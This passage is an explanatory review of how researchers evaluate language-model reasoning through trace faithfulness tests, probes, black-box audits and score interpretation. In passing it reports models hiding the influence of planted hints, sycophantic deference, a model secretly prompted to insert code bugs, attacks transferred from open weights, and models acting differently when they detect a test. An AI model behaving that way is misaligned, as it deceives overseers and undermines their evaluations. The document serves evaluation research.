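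Bubeck, by contrast, told Quanta that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would". Pfau and colleagues, in their own paper on dots, give a more precise argument for taking traces seriously, based on the theory of computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, and a result computed in one layer can feed only into later layers. Dots let the model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer series in which each calculation needs the previous result. For that, it has to write a result down and read it back in at the first layer.

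Imagine following a coin under a row of cups while someone swaps them hundreds of times. If the model must process the swaps one after another and there are more of them than its layers can handle, it can't get the answer reliably without recording some intermediate positions. (This assumes, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, that there is no way to process such swaps in a few parallel steps.)

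This argument seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than Bubeck's. It shows that the answer to a sufficiently long serial problem must depend on something in the trace. It doesn't show that the model records its results in a form people can read, or that the rest of the trace is relevant. It also has little bearing on problems that a large model can solve within its layers, which may include many of the problems in MATH. So a model could write steps it doesn't need on an easy problem and still depend on the steps it writes on a hard one.

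### When the content matters

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested five open-weight models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from gpt-oss, on hard multiple-choice questions. They inserted different texts of the same length where the trace would go and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy changed as follows, compared with no trace at all:

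| Inserted text | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

This seems to be the opposite of the maze result because the experiments changed different things. The maze models had trained on irrelevant traces and had half a million chances to find another way to use the extra tokens. Ballon and colleagues gave irrelevant traces to models that had not trained on them, and those models needed the right content.

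Traces often state the answer near the end, where a model can simply copy it, and accuracy did rise fastest in the last 40% of the trace. Still, the models could not answer nearly as well without a trace, so generating it must have helped them find the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models use information in these traces. It doesn't show that the written steps describe how the models reached their answers, and Ballon and colleagues don't assume that they do.

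An evaluator with an open-weight model could start by comparing the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. If the model does just as well without it, the reasoning is unnecessary and may reveal little about how the model reached its answer. If accuracy drops sharply, at least part of the reasoning matters, and changing individual steps can help show which part.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

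An answer can depend on every step of a trace and still have a cause that doesn't appear in the trace. Suppose a question includes the remark "a professor thinks the answer is C". The remark might lead the model to write an argument for C, which might then lead it to answer C. Changing the steps of the argument would show that the answer depends on them, but it would not show why the model argued for C.

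Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the model chooses an answer only when it sees the hint, the hint affected its choice, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention it. Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models relied on planted hints without acknowledging them. This test can show that a trace is unfaithful, but a model that mentions the hint might still leave out influences that nobody tested.

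Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta he doubts that reinforcement learning, the usual way of training reasoning models, gives them an incentive to write faithful traces.

### What a summary removes

Providers of closed models hide the raw trace, so most evaluators see a summary at best. Kambhampati and colleagues classify these summaries as after-the-fact explanations. Because the model computes its answer from the raw trace, editing the summary reveals nothing about what the answer depends on, so none of the causal tests described above will work on it.

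Summaries can also remove signs of bad reasoning. In one trace, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It listed some factors, concluded that the greatest common factor was 4, and got 15. Then it factored both numbers, got 12 as the greatest common factor instead, wrote that it was confused, and repeated the calculation before giving the right answer, 23. A summary could truthfully report that the model factored both numbers, found 12 and added 11. The reader would see a sound solution and not know that the model nearly answered 15.

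### Scoring the quality of a trace

That example comes from Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, who want to distinguish models that get equally many answers right but reason differently. They sample 16 traces for each problem and estimate the model's confidence in each one from the probabilities of its least likely tokens. They keep the 10% of traces with the highest confidence, because many systems choose the answer they are most confident in. GPT-4o-mini then grades a sample of these traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, usefulness, factual accuracy and what Pathak and colleagues call faithfulness. The final score is the average, rescaled from 0 to 100.

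One study scored the reasoning of nine open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. On 500 problems from MATH, DS-R1-7B (a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) and Qwen2.5-Math both got 63.6% right, but DS-R1-7B scored 94.0 for reasoning and Qwen2.5-Math scored 77.5.

However, these models were equally accurate only in their ordinary answers. On their most confident traces, DS-R1-7B was right 77.1% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math 49.8%, averaged over six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini also saw the correct answer when it graded, so it may have given Qwen2.5-Math lower marks partly because more of those answers were wrong.

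A comparison with Phi-4-Reasoning largely avoids this problem. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on 79.3% of its most confident traces, slightly more often than DS-R1-7B, but its average score was 69.7, compared with 88.5 for DS-R1-7B. This was mainly because it often kept repeating itself after solving a problem, which raised its measured confidence and lowered its score. The score can therefore separate models of similar accuracy, but here the difference mostly reflected repetition, which may not mean that the reasoning behind the answer was worse.

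Pathak and colleagues validated GPT-4o-mini's grades against those of ten people, who also saw the correct answers. The grades were within one point of the human ones 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Two graders picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time, so the correlation is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini ranks written arguments somewhat as people do. But it doesn't show that the score measures how a model reached its answer, because "faithfulness" here means that a trace is consistent and has no unexplained leaps. A model that recalled 21 and then wrote out Euclid's divisions would get full marks.

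Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) rely less on a model's judgment. They break a reasoning trace for a logic puzzle into separate claims, such as which number goes in a cell, and a program checks each claim against the puzzle. A language model still identifies which claims follow from which, and the researchers inspected its work by hand. In one example, Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, once through a focused series of deductions and once with many claims that didn't contribute to the solution. Both answers were correct, so answer accuracy can't distinguish the two attempts. More focused traces also tended to contain more accurate claims. The method works only when a program can check the claims.

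A reasoning trace that reads smoothly may not be more likely to end in a right answer. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a classifier to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences. Across seven models and four datasets, they found no significant correlation between accuracy and this measure of coherence. With only 28 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so they could have missed a modest one. The measure also counts useful corrections as contradictions, such as "the factor is 4" followed by "no, it is 12".

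### Behaviours that look like careful thought

Reasoning models often stop to correct themselves, consider alternatives or express doubt. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether these habits go with right answers. GPT-4o labelled behaviours in 15,282 traces by 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about half of them reasoning models. For each behaviour, they calculated its *lift*:

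lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

The table gives the lift for language models. Its last column compares eight attempts by one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, at the same question:

| Behaviour | How common in reasoning models | How common in the others | Lift (points) | Lift on the same question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
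| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | about as common as in the others | – | +79.6 | +30.5 |

The last column matters because a useful habit can look harmful when a model uses it mostly on hard questions. Suppose a model corrects itself on 80 of 100 hard questions and 10 of 100 easy ones. It gets 40% of the hard questions right when it corrects itself and 30% when it doesn't. On the easy ones, it gets 95% and 90% right. Self-correction goes with better results on both kinds of question, yet overall the model is right 46% of the time with it and 79% without it.

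On the same question, self-correction predicted a right answer almost as well as well-matched confidence did. Among traces in which GPT-4o found a mistake, those with self-correction were also 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer. The finding that common behaviours need not predict correctness is therefore well supported for expressing uncertainty and testing hypotheses, but much less so for self-correction.

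The result for confidence is suspiciously strong. Language models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o rated their confidence as appropriate, and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o had the correct answers, and a confident argument is bound to look overconfident to anyone who knows its conclusion is wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o seldom rated confidence as appropriate for lucky guesses, but GPT-4o had also classified which answers were lucky guesses.

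GPT-4o's labels agreed moderately well with those of three other AI judges, and matched a manual check of 120 traces in 95.1% of decisions on six main behaviours. Neither comparison shows whether GPT-4o would have given the same labels without knowing the answers.

A small experiment avoids that problem by measuring accuracy directly. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, choose the right framework and notice missing information, its accuracy on MATH problems rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they told it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. On graduate-level science questions, neither instruction made a statistically significant difference. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

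Nyandwi and colleagues also looked for the labelled behaviours in Qwen3-4B's activations. A simple classifier detected well-matched confidence with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. But a model's activations reflect the sentence it is processing whether or not that sentence affects the answer, so detecting a behaviour there doesn't show that the model used it to solve the problem.

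## How much is lost without access to the internals?

Nyandwi and colleagues could look for well-matched confidence inside Qwen3-4B only because its developer publishes the weights. Evaluators of closed models usually have only black-box access. AI auditors, who check systems against a set standard for a regulator, a customer or the public, disagree about how much this limit matters.

### The dispute over black-box audits

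*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than question a model and read its replies. An auditor with the weights can inspect activations, train the model further, or calculate which small changes to an input would push the output in a chosen direction. The paper also argues that auditors should see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

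Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She answered their five criticisms one by one:

| Casper and colleagues | O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
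| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter on its outputs | An audit should find out whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, because a system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations that use only inputs and outputs are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
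| The results give little help with fixing a fault | Fixing faults is an engineer's job, and an auditor who did it would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil agrees that black-box audits can't locate faults, explain decisions reliably, or tell engineers what to fix, but she thinks an auditor's job is only to decide whether a system is harming people. Casper and colleagues also expect audits to explain decisions to the people affected, help developers fix faults, and provide evidence that certain failures won't happen.

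Her approach works well for a system with a long record, such as a hiring tool. Just as 300 random cases will usually reveal a 1% difference, 100,000 random decisions will usually reveal failures with a rate of 3 in 100,000. An auditor who finds none can be fairly sure the failure rate is lower than that, and doesn't need to know how the tool works as long as future applicants resemble past ones.

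But a new general-purpose model has no such record. If people send it a billion requests, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would still mean 30,000 failures. Some users also search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and a random sample is a poor guide to what they will find. Casper and colleagues point out that people developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them from an open-source model's weights, then trying them on the closed models. Training a model on a few more examples can also reveal abilities that a low score hides, by bringing back ones its developer had tried to remove.

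Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to activations might add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can find examples of pandering or fail to find any. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

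The logic seems right, but it will rarely help in practice. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere. An auditor who found that representation would learn only that the model could pander, and would still have to compare its answers to the two kinds of user to find out whether it does.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that how much more they need depends on the hypothesis being tested. The choice of default hypothesis settles who has the burden of proof, as a legal presumption does. If the default is that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, an auditor needs to see enough of the tool's decisions to reject it, but no number of decisions could show whether the developer followed good practice.

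It seems better to settle the question for each claim separately than to argue about audits in general. Answers alone can support the claim that a model gets 90% of random greatest common divisor problems right, but an evaluator would need more to show that it runs Euclid's method.

### Predicting mistakes from follow-up questions

An evaluator may also want to know which of a model's answers to trust. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, compared predictions based on a model's replies with predictions based on its activations. Their method works as follows:

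1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Show it the question and its answer, add a yes-or-no question such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and record the probability it gives to "yes".
3. Do this with about 50 follow-up questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4 wrote 40 of them.
4. Repeat these steps on many questions with known answers, and fit a formula that predicts from the probabilities whether each answer was right.

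The formula is a *linear predictor*, which multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

s = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅₀p₅₀

chance that the answer is right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose there were only two follow-up questions, with b = −1 and weights of 3 and −2. If the model says "yes" to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, then s = 1.3 and the predicted chance is 79%. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, then s = −0.6 and the chance is 35%. Sam and colleagues also add the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer and, when it has to choose among fixed options, the probability of each one.

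They measured how often a predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the averages for three Llama 3 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Test | One question about confidence | All follow-up questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (open-ended) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
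| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| WinoGrande | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval (hallucinations) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The follow-up questions did much better than activations on the open-ended tests and much worse on hate speech. They did better in 12 of 21 comparisons when each model is counted separately. A predictor based on the follow-up questions and trained on one open-ended test also worked on the other, scoring 0.90 and 0.79 for the largest model, while the activation predictor fell to chance.

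A model's internals still contain at least as much information as its replies, because the model computes its replies from its activations, and anyone with internal access can ask the follow-up questions too. The activation predictor used only the activations at the last token, and on the open-ended tests it did worse than a single question about confidence. Sam and colleagues therefore outperformed one simple way of reading activations, and a better one might have outperformed their method.

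The method worked less well on closed models, where evaluators need it most. On the open-ended tests, it scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, about as well as sampling ten answers and checking whether they agreed. On school mathematics and programming problems, the follow-up questions scored between 0.68 and 0.79, while checking agreement did no better than guessing.

Casper and colleagues would call this "grey-box" access, because it uses the probabilities of the model's replies, which providers increasingly withhold. An evaluator without them can estimate them by asking each follow-up question repeatedly and counting how often the model says "yes". If the true probability is 0.8, 20 replies give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09. With 50 follow-up questions, checking one answer this way takes 1,000 replies. When Sam and colleagues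 simulated such sampling for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, the score fell by less than 0.02.

An evaluator can use the predictor to choose which answers to check, but not to learn how the model reached them. Sam and colleagues found that the model's responses to unrelated text, used in place of the follow-up questions, also helped to predict mistakes, though usually less well. The method therefore doesn't depend on the model giving a sensible account of itself, and the researchers treat the probabilities as abstract inputs, not explanations.

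The same replies can also show that a provider has changed something. When Sam and colleagues secretly instructed GPT-4o-mini to put bugs in its code, a predictor distinguished it from the normal version every time. Another scored 0.998 at telling GPT-4o-mini from three other models. Such predictors could help an evaluator detect when a provider changes a model without changing its name, but the evaluator first needs labelled examples of both versions.

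### Checking reasoning steps from the inside

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect wrong steps in a model's written reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. Then DeepSeek-R1, or Qwen3-8B itself, labelled each step as right or wrong, given the correct final answer. The probe learned to predict these labels from Qwen3-8B's activations, without any change to Qwen3-8B.

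Ni and colleagues compared the probe with *process reward models*, which are language models trained to judge steps from the text alone. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Random flagging scores about the share of steps that are wrong, so the baseline differs between subjects:

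| | Random | Best text reader | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.498 |
| Planning and general knowledge | 0.368 | 0.595 | 0.667 |
| All eight tests | 0.278 | 0.565 | 0.604 |

The probe had fewer than 10 million parameters and the best text reader had about 7 billion. Both were trained only on mathematics, and the probe generalized better to other subjects.

On the larger Qwen3-32B, the best text reader beat the probe by 0.613 to 0.585. Its lead came entirely from a test of school arithmetic, on which it scored 0.930 and the probe scored 0.535. Without that test, the probe would have led by 0.592 to 0.568.

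The practical benefit was modest. Qwen3-8B got 59.8% of questions right on average in a single attempt. Using a probe to choose among several attempts raised this to 62.8% at best, compared with 61.5% for the best text reader. Choosing a right attempt whenever there was one would have given 72.1%.

Combining the text reader with the probe worked better than using either alone on all three mathematics tests. On MATH, for example, the text reader scored 0.586, the probe 0.529, and the combination 0.613. This suggests that the activations contain information that the text reader missed. It isn't conclusive, because two text readers that make different mistakes might also do better together. The text readers were also small, and a leading model might find more of the errors by reading the same steps.

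Artem Shelmanov, one of the developers, calls the probe "a kind of lie detector" in MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026). He compares it to electrodes on the model's brain that detect hesitation. If the probe mainly detects hesitation, it will probably miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

A probe also works only on the model it was trained for, so an auditor who relied on probes would have to train new ones for each system and each retrained version. An auditor can reuse the same black-box test in both cases, which Cen and Alur count as an advantage.

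### Tasks on which reading the trace falls short

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues looked for facts about a model that a strong reader can't get from its trace. They published nine tasks, eight using traces from Qwen3-32B and one using conversations with Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5.2 read the text and was given at most a handful of examples. The other methods, which included several kinds of probe and a simple classifier based on word frequencies, learned from many labelled examples.

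One task is close to judging how a model reached a right answer. The prompt includes a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and B is always correct. Qwen gives the same final answer whether it works out B for itself or defers to the professor. To find out which questions the hint affected, Ivanova and colleagues ran each one 50 times with the hint and 50 times without. They then used each method to judge from a single trace whether Qwen had followed the hint.

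For most of the tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly rejects. Guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always saying "yes" scores 0. On the professor task, three of the methods scored:

| | Questions like those in training | A new kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
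| Probe of the whole trace's activations | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 did best on familiar questions, but the probe did best on new ones, which were about everyday physical tasks. This is some evidence that activations can reveal deference that is hard to see in the text, though there were only 20 new questions.

Ivanova and colleagues needed only black-box access to decide which questions the hint affected. An evaluator who can run a question 100 times can do the same without a probe. The probe is more useful to someone who has one trace and can't repeat the question, such as a person monitoring a model in use.

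GPT-5.2 failed most at predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The probes ranked the cases well, scoring above 0.90 where guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5.2 had to apply information from other subjects, it answered "yes" at least 93% of the time, although only half the cases were positive. Even if it caught every positive case, it must have answered "yes" to at least 86% of the negative ones. Its score, which multiplies the share of positives caught by the share of negatives correctly identified, therefore could not have exceeded 0.14. But the word-frequency classifier, which used only the text, also beat GPT-5.2 easily on this task.

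On unfamiliar material, the word-frequency classifier and the probe of the whole trace had the best typical scores across the seven main tasks. Much of their advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore seems to come from training on labelled examples, which someone without access to the model's internals can also do if they have the traces.

On other tasks, internals helped little or not at all. GPT-5.2 was better than most probes at detecting whether a trace was unusually long for its question. No method did well at recognising when Qwen's answer was one it rarely gives. Probes explained 42% of the variation in how undecided Qwen was partway through its reasoning, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. On new datasets, though, every method typically did worse at this than always guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tasks may be impossible, and that they tried only one model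 as a reader.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can score well without detecting what the evaluator wants to detect. Another of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks was to detect when Qwen had changed its view to agree with a user. A measure of Qwen's uncertainty scored 0.83 by itself, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe that did well might therefore have detected uncertainty instead of deference.

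He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, used probes to test whether small models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On syntax, the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked directly. The researchers infer that the models' competence exceeds their performance.

They also checked how much of the score came from the probe itself. They replaced the activations for each sentence with random numbers and trained the probe again. Since those numbers contain nothing about grammar, a probe that still beats 0.5 must be exploiting some accident of the data. He and colleagues corrected for this:

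corrected score = score on activations × (1 + (0.5 − score on random numbers) ÷ 0.5)

If a probe scores 0.90 on the activations and 0.60 on random numbers, its corrected score is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. An evaluator also has to test the probe on examples that weren't in its training data, because a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit almost any set of yes-or-no labels on 4,000 examples, even labels chosen by tossing a coin.

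He and colleagues suggest that their method could serve as a reliable ground truth for competence. This claim is too strong, because the probe learned from labelled sentences and may have supplied part of the skill. Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is in the model, not that the model uses it.

Suppose a model finds greatest common divisors with a shortcut that ignores every prime except 2 and 3. When it reads 1071 and 462, it might still represent that 7 divides both. An evaluator who detected this with a probe might conclude that the model takes 7 into account, even though it would answer 3 instead of 21.

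To find out whether a model uses the information, an evaluator has to change it and check whether the output changes, as Sun and colleagues did when they replaced their graders' activations for an answer. If a model answers 21, the evaluator could alter its activations so that the probe no longer finds a common factor of 7. If the answer then changed to 3, that would be good evidence that the model uses this information, especially if random changes of the same size left the answer at 21. If the answer didn't change, the model might not use the information, or it might have a second copy elsewhere.

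### What outside evaluators can see in 2026

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The groups testing GPT-5, for instance, looked for deception and skill at cyberattacks, to supplement OpenAI's tests under its own safety framework. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got more access for a trial assessment of risks from AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

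In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees. This includes much of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

A team from METR began receiving similar access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details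 of how Anthropic builds its models.

Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Most customers and researchers still have only black-box access to these models, so they depend on the embedded evaluators to say what they could inspect.

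## When is answer quality a good enough proxy, and how should a study use it?

Someone who sees only a model's answers needs to know how far a right answer should raise their confidence in reasoning they can't inspect. This depends on the share of attempts in which the model reasons soundly (s), the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer (a), and the chance that unsound reasoning ends in a right answer anyway (g). By Bayes' rule,

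chance that the reasoning was sound, given a right answer = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × g)

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 four-option questions and reasons soundly on half of them. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, which gives 475 right answers. On the other 500 questions, the model guesses at random and gets 125 right. Of its 600 right answers, 475 (79%) came from sound reasoning. If a guess succeeded only 2% of the time, there would be 10 lucky answers instead of 125, and 98% of the right answers would come from sound reasoning.

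Now suppose a weaker model reasons soundly on only a fifth of the questions:

| | Four options | A guess succeeds 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Half of attempts are sound** | 79% | 98% |
| **A fifth of attempts are sound** | 49% | 92% |

With four options, a right answer from the weaker model is about as likely to come from luck as from sound reasoning. A right answer multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by a ÷ g, where a is the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer and g is the chance that a guess does. This ratio is 3.8 with four options and 47.5 when guesses rarely work.

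An evaluator doesn't know s in advance but can estimate it from the score, because the score equals s × a + (1 − s) × g. Rearranging gives

s = (score − g) ÷ (a − g)

A score of 60% on four-option questions gives s = 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or one half. But this assumes that unsound reasoning does no better than a random guess. If the model can often rule out two of the options, unsound reasoning might be right 40% of the time (g = 0.40). Then the same score means that only 36% of attempts were sound, and that only 58% of the right answers came from sound reasoning. We can't tell from the score which value of g is correct. Unsound reasoning can even be nearly as accurate as sound reasoning, with g close to a, as it was for GPT-5.5's shortcuts on the hard science questions used by Ren and colleagues.

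The evaluator also has to decide what counts as unsound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but ended in a right answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer, and the model had corrected some of the errors in the other 22 itself. An evaluator who counts any trace with an error as unsound would reject all 24, while one who requires only a valid argument would reject two.

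### How the format lets wrong reasoning pass

Seok Hwan Song and colleagues measured how often right answers and sound reasoning come apart in different formats, in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. They put 300 arithmetic problems and 300 deduction problems to five models as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Trained students then read the replies and accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct. On the deduction problems in true-or-false form, two of the models did as follows:

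| | Right answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 7B**, when "true" was correct | 99.3% | 30.7% |
| **Gemma 7B**, when "false" was correct | 19.0% | 2.7% |
| **GPT-3.5**, when "true" was correct | 16.3% | 48.7% |
| **GPT-3.5**, when "false" was correct | 92.7% | 53.7% |

Gemma nearly always answered "true", so when "true" was correct, at most 31% of its right answers came from sound reasoning. GPT-3.5 leaned towards "false". Averaging the two versions removes the benefit of always giving the same answer, but the resulting ranking is still misleading. Gemma got 59% right and GPT-3.5 got 55%, although GPT-3.5 reasoned soundly three times as often.

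On the arithmetic problems, Gemma's accuracy was 88 percentage points higher when "true" was correct than when "false" was. Telling it to solve the problem before choosing reduced the gap to 13 points.

Multiple-choice scores sometimes understated how well the models reasoned. In one version of the arithmetic problems, none of the numbers offered was right, so the correct choice was always "something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned soundly on 80.0% of these problems but chose the correct option on only 16.7%. The models often picked the number closest to their own result instead.

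These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates don't apply to current ones. Song and colleagues also give a single figure for both reasoning and answers on the short-answer questions, so their results can't show how often faulty reasoning produced a right answer there.

Stronger models can make better use of multiple-choice options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with the options shown before the model reasoned, after it reasoned, or not at all. Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results, because they used information in the options. In the formula, this raises g. An evaluator could send the question first and the options later, but a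 model whose reasoning can't be turned off may reason again when the options arrive.

Asking for a free-text answer avoids this problem but requires a grader, and graders have biases. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, an AI judge rated free-text answers from 0 to 100. When the pass mark was 60 or more, multiple-choice scores were higher than free-text scores in every comparison, and the gap grew as the pass mark rose. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because the judge compared each answer with the text of the correct option, and a model that described the right event in different words could lose credit. Dropping the options may therefore lower a as well as g.

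### What makes an answer informative

*New questions* keep g low, because a model that has memorised the answer can be right without reasoning soundly. Suppose a guess succeeds 2% of the time, but the model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions it can't solve. Then g is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31%, and the 92% in the first table falls to 43%. Unpublished questions are the best protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme to test models on data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. New questions aren't enough if the model can look up the answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, recommends turning off internet access unless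 the task needs it.

*Answers that are hard to guess or search for* also lower g. A large range of possible answers helps less if the model can check its guesses. If each guess has a 2% chance of being right and the model can recognise the right one, trying 20 guesses succeeds 33% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that problems with short answers that are easy to check were especially prone to shortcuts. (Searching is harmless when, as with the six consecutive primes, finding a match proves the answer.)

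If the evaluator has to use multiple choice, asking each question several times with the options changed can help. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that random guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. Even three attempts with four options reduce g from 25% to 1.6%, while a falls only from 95% to 86%. These figures assume independent attempts. A model that picks the most precise-looking number will pick it every time, so g will hardly change.

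A *blind baseline* gives a minimum for g. For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can remove the question and show the model only the options. If the model still gets 40% right, then 40% is a more realistic value for g than 25%. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models, given a few examples, answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. The true g may be higher, because a model that sees the question can also use shortcuts that depend on it.

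A *fixed computing budget* matters because both a and g change with the amount of reasoning a model can do. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped Qwen3-14B at different points on general-knowledge questions with up to ten options. It got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, and 76.6% with up to 8,192. They also compared effort settings on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. When they cut off high-effort reasoning at the length where low- or medium-effort reasoning had finished, the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, but high effort could reach higher accuracy when allowed to finish. Because the limit affects which setting looks better, a comparison that doesn't state it is hard to interpret. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, list evaluation at matched budgets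 among the field's central open problems.

Finally, the *model has to perform as well as it can*, mainly so that the evaluator can interpret its wrong answers. Suppose half of attempts are sound, and sound reasoning gives a right answer 95% of the time (a), while unsound reasoning does so 2% of the time (g). Then only 5% of wrong answers come from sound reasoning. If refusals, token limits or a confusing prompt reduce a to 60%, the share rises to 29%. NAAIMES advises evaluators to adjust the prompt and settings to suit the model, using different questions from those they report scores on. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that just happens to work on the test questions. It also warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test, and may detect one without mentioning it.

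### Which claims a score can support

When these conditions hold, a score can support some claims with few further assumptions and others only with much more evidence. Here they are in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

| Claim | What it requires besides a score |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds on similar tasks | A random sample of those tasks, and the same version and settings in use |
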